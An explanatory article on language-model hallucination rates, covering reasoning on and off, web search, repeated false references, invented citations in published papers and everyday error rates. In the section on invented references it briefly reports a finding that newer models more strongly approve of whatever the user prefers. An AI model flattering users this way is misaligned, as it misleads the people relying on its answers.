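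In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. Reasoning seemed to make hallucination worse, but OpenAI noted in its system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests, that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones.

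But o1 also reasons before it answers, so the comparison shows that a newer reasoning model can invent more than an older one, not that reasoning was the cause. Fan and colleagues ran a better test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. Reasoning lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

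There were some exceptions to the averages. GPT-5.2's rate on medical guidelines was slightly higher with reasoning (74.0%) than without it (72.7%). Reasoning also raised the share of replies with invented code from 22.7% to 30.0% in Python, the most familiar of the four programming languages tested.

More reasoning did not reliably improve on a little. Fan and colleagues varied the effort that two models put into legal questions:

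| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | not tested |
| Low | 28.8% | 46.2% |
| Medium | 33.5% | 44.7% |
| High | 25.7% | 44.8% |

Models that reason more tend to write longer answers with more claims. In this test, Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different sources at high effort and 734 at low effort, but its error rate barely changed. The researchers checked at most five claims per reply, so the rate does not show how many unsupported claims a whole answer contains. At the same error rate, an answer with 20 claims would have twice as many unsupported claims as an answer with 10.

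Reasoning can also change how often a model declines to answer. On a separate set of short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts. DeepSeek tended to abstain less with reasoning. This difference is easier to explain by the rewards the developers used in training than by reasoning itself.

### Search finds the source, but the model still has to read it

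Search removes most errors on short questions. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 without search answered about half of the SimpleQA questions correctly. With reasoning and web search, its accuracy was 95.1%, according to a figure cited by Fan and colleagues. That is close to the highest possible score, because about 3% of the test's own answers are thought to be wrong.

When an answer must report what a paper or guideline contains, search helps much less. In the research conversations, Fan and colleagues recorded failed references and failed contents separately:

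| Model | False references | Unsupported contents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search cut false references by about four fifths for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It cut unsupported content by about two thirds for Opus 4.5 but by less than a third for GPT-5.2.

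Some claims fail both checks, which obscures how many cite a real work correctly but misreport it. Subtracting the false references from all failed claims gives that share. Search barely changed it for GPT-5.2, from 75.3 − 28.1 = 47.2% to 52.6 − 6.4 = 46.2%, but roughly halved it for Opus 4.5, from 45.4% to 22.6%.

Fan and colleagues think the difference between references and contents reflects what is available online. A paper's title appears in many places, including other papers' reference lists, but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model could therefore confirm that a paper exists and still fill in its findings from memory. Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT did, and GPT cited research papers more often, which the researchers suggest is why Claude's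 contents improved more. If so, part of Claude's advantage came from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Search did not help everywhere. With search, the rates for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and Opus 4.5 on programming rose slightly, but chance could explain increases that small.

### Errors that return and facts that are half known

In the three fields that required citations, error rates rose from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues had found with running totals. In conversations about research, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of the 166 false references from its first replies (20%), and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

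For most models, these repeats made up fewer than one in ten of the early false references, so they may explain only a small part of the rise. Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions were harder. The second model had instructions to be specific, and a conversation that starts with a general topic can soon reach details that appear on few web pages. In programming, error rates fell over the three turns, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the task narrowing from building a whole program to repairing one function.

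To find out what makes a model guess, the researchers also wrote 350 short questions. Some were about real but obscure paintings and papers, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording but asked about paintings and papers that do not exist. The models tended to guess when the item was real and were more likely to decline to answer when it was invented.

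An obscure painting may appear on a gallery's website and in a few reviews, which could be enough for a model to recognise its name but not to learn its dimensions. The *HalluHard* website calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which a question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar error when it credited Karpathy with someone else's paper. An invented title doesn't appear in any such sources, so a test that uses only invented names can make a model look more cautious than it is with real questions.

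### Have invented references disappeared?

False references were once the best-known kind of hallucination. In November 2026 *Nature* reported on an analysis, co-written by a researcher at Stanford University, which found that the newest models almost never invent academic sources. According to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, the researchers collected 50 widely cited findings about the behaviour of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then ran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026.

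Nearly half of the 50 behaviours had mostly disappeared in the newer models, on average about 16 months after a paper first described them. Three had become stronger, including a tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. The researchers published the analysis as a blog post without peer review.

Reusing the original prompts makes the comparison between old and new models fair, but the prompts had been public for months or years. Developers may have trained their models on them or on similar examples, and a model could pass these tests while still inventing references elsewhere. If the newest models looked up the references, the improvement would also be weak evidence of better memory.

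However, a large improvement is plausible because, as Kalai and Vempala noted, most titles appear on several web pages. Invented references should therefore be easier to train away than invented birthdays.

Models from 2025 still gave false citations. In *GhostCite* (2026), researchers at Nankai and Tsinghua universities asked 13 models for 375,440 citations across 40 areas of computer science. ZDNet Korea reports that between 14% and 95% of the citations were false, depending on the model. The rate was 51% for GPT-5 and 22% for Claude 4. Almost 99% of the citations dated 2025 were false. That fits a failure of memory, because a model's training text contains few papers from just before its cutoff and none from after it.

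Many of these references end up in published work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained at least 146,932 invented references. These were especially common in fields that adopted AI quickly, in papers whose wording suggested help from a language model, and among small teams and early-career researchers. Preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them.

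Yin's count does not contradict the Stanford analysis, since the 2025 papers predate the newest models. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, also pointed out that many people use older models. False references may therefore keep appearing in papers for some time after the best models stop producing them. HalluHard also suggests that a reader who checks only that a cited paper exists will miss any claim the paper does not support.

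### The error rate in everyday use

Hard tests such as SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience are useful for comparing models because easy tests no longer distinguish between them. But because their questions are hard, these tests can't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use.

Hallucination rates can vary greatly with the choice of test. On LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models can have rates as low as about 1% even without search. On HalluHard, GPT-5 models without search had rates of 65% to 85%. HalluHard covers more obscure topics, requires a source for every claim and uses a stricter checker. OpenAI tested five of its 2025 reasoning models with browsing switched on and measured rates of 0.6% to 5.7% on LongFact and FActScore, another test of long answers.

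A user's error rate depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 37% of obscure questions and 0.5% of common ones. If 5% of someone's questions are obscure, the overall error rate is

0.05 × 37% + 0.95 × 0.5% ≈ 2.3%

For a researcher who asks obscure questions half the time, it would be about 19%, with the same model.

The closest measurement to everyday use comes from OpenAI, which tested its models on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, an AI news site, gives these results from the GPT-5.2 system card:

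| Model, with reasoning | Incorrect claims | Replies with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than the model it replaced, so progress was not steady. At GPT-5.2's rate, someone who reads 20 replies a day would see about one major error a day, even though more than 99% of the claims are correct.

ChatGPT can search the web, so these rates may be lower than they would be for answers from memory alone. OpenAI also chose the prompts and used another AI model to grade the answers, and outsiders cannot easily check the results without access to the conversations. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* raises a similar concern about a Google-designed test on which a Google model came first. The model that graded ChatGPT's answers may also miss errors about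 obscure subjects, where reliable sources are hard to find and models are most likely to be wrong.
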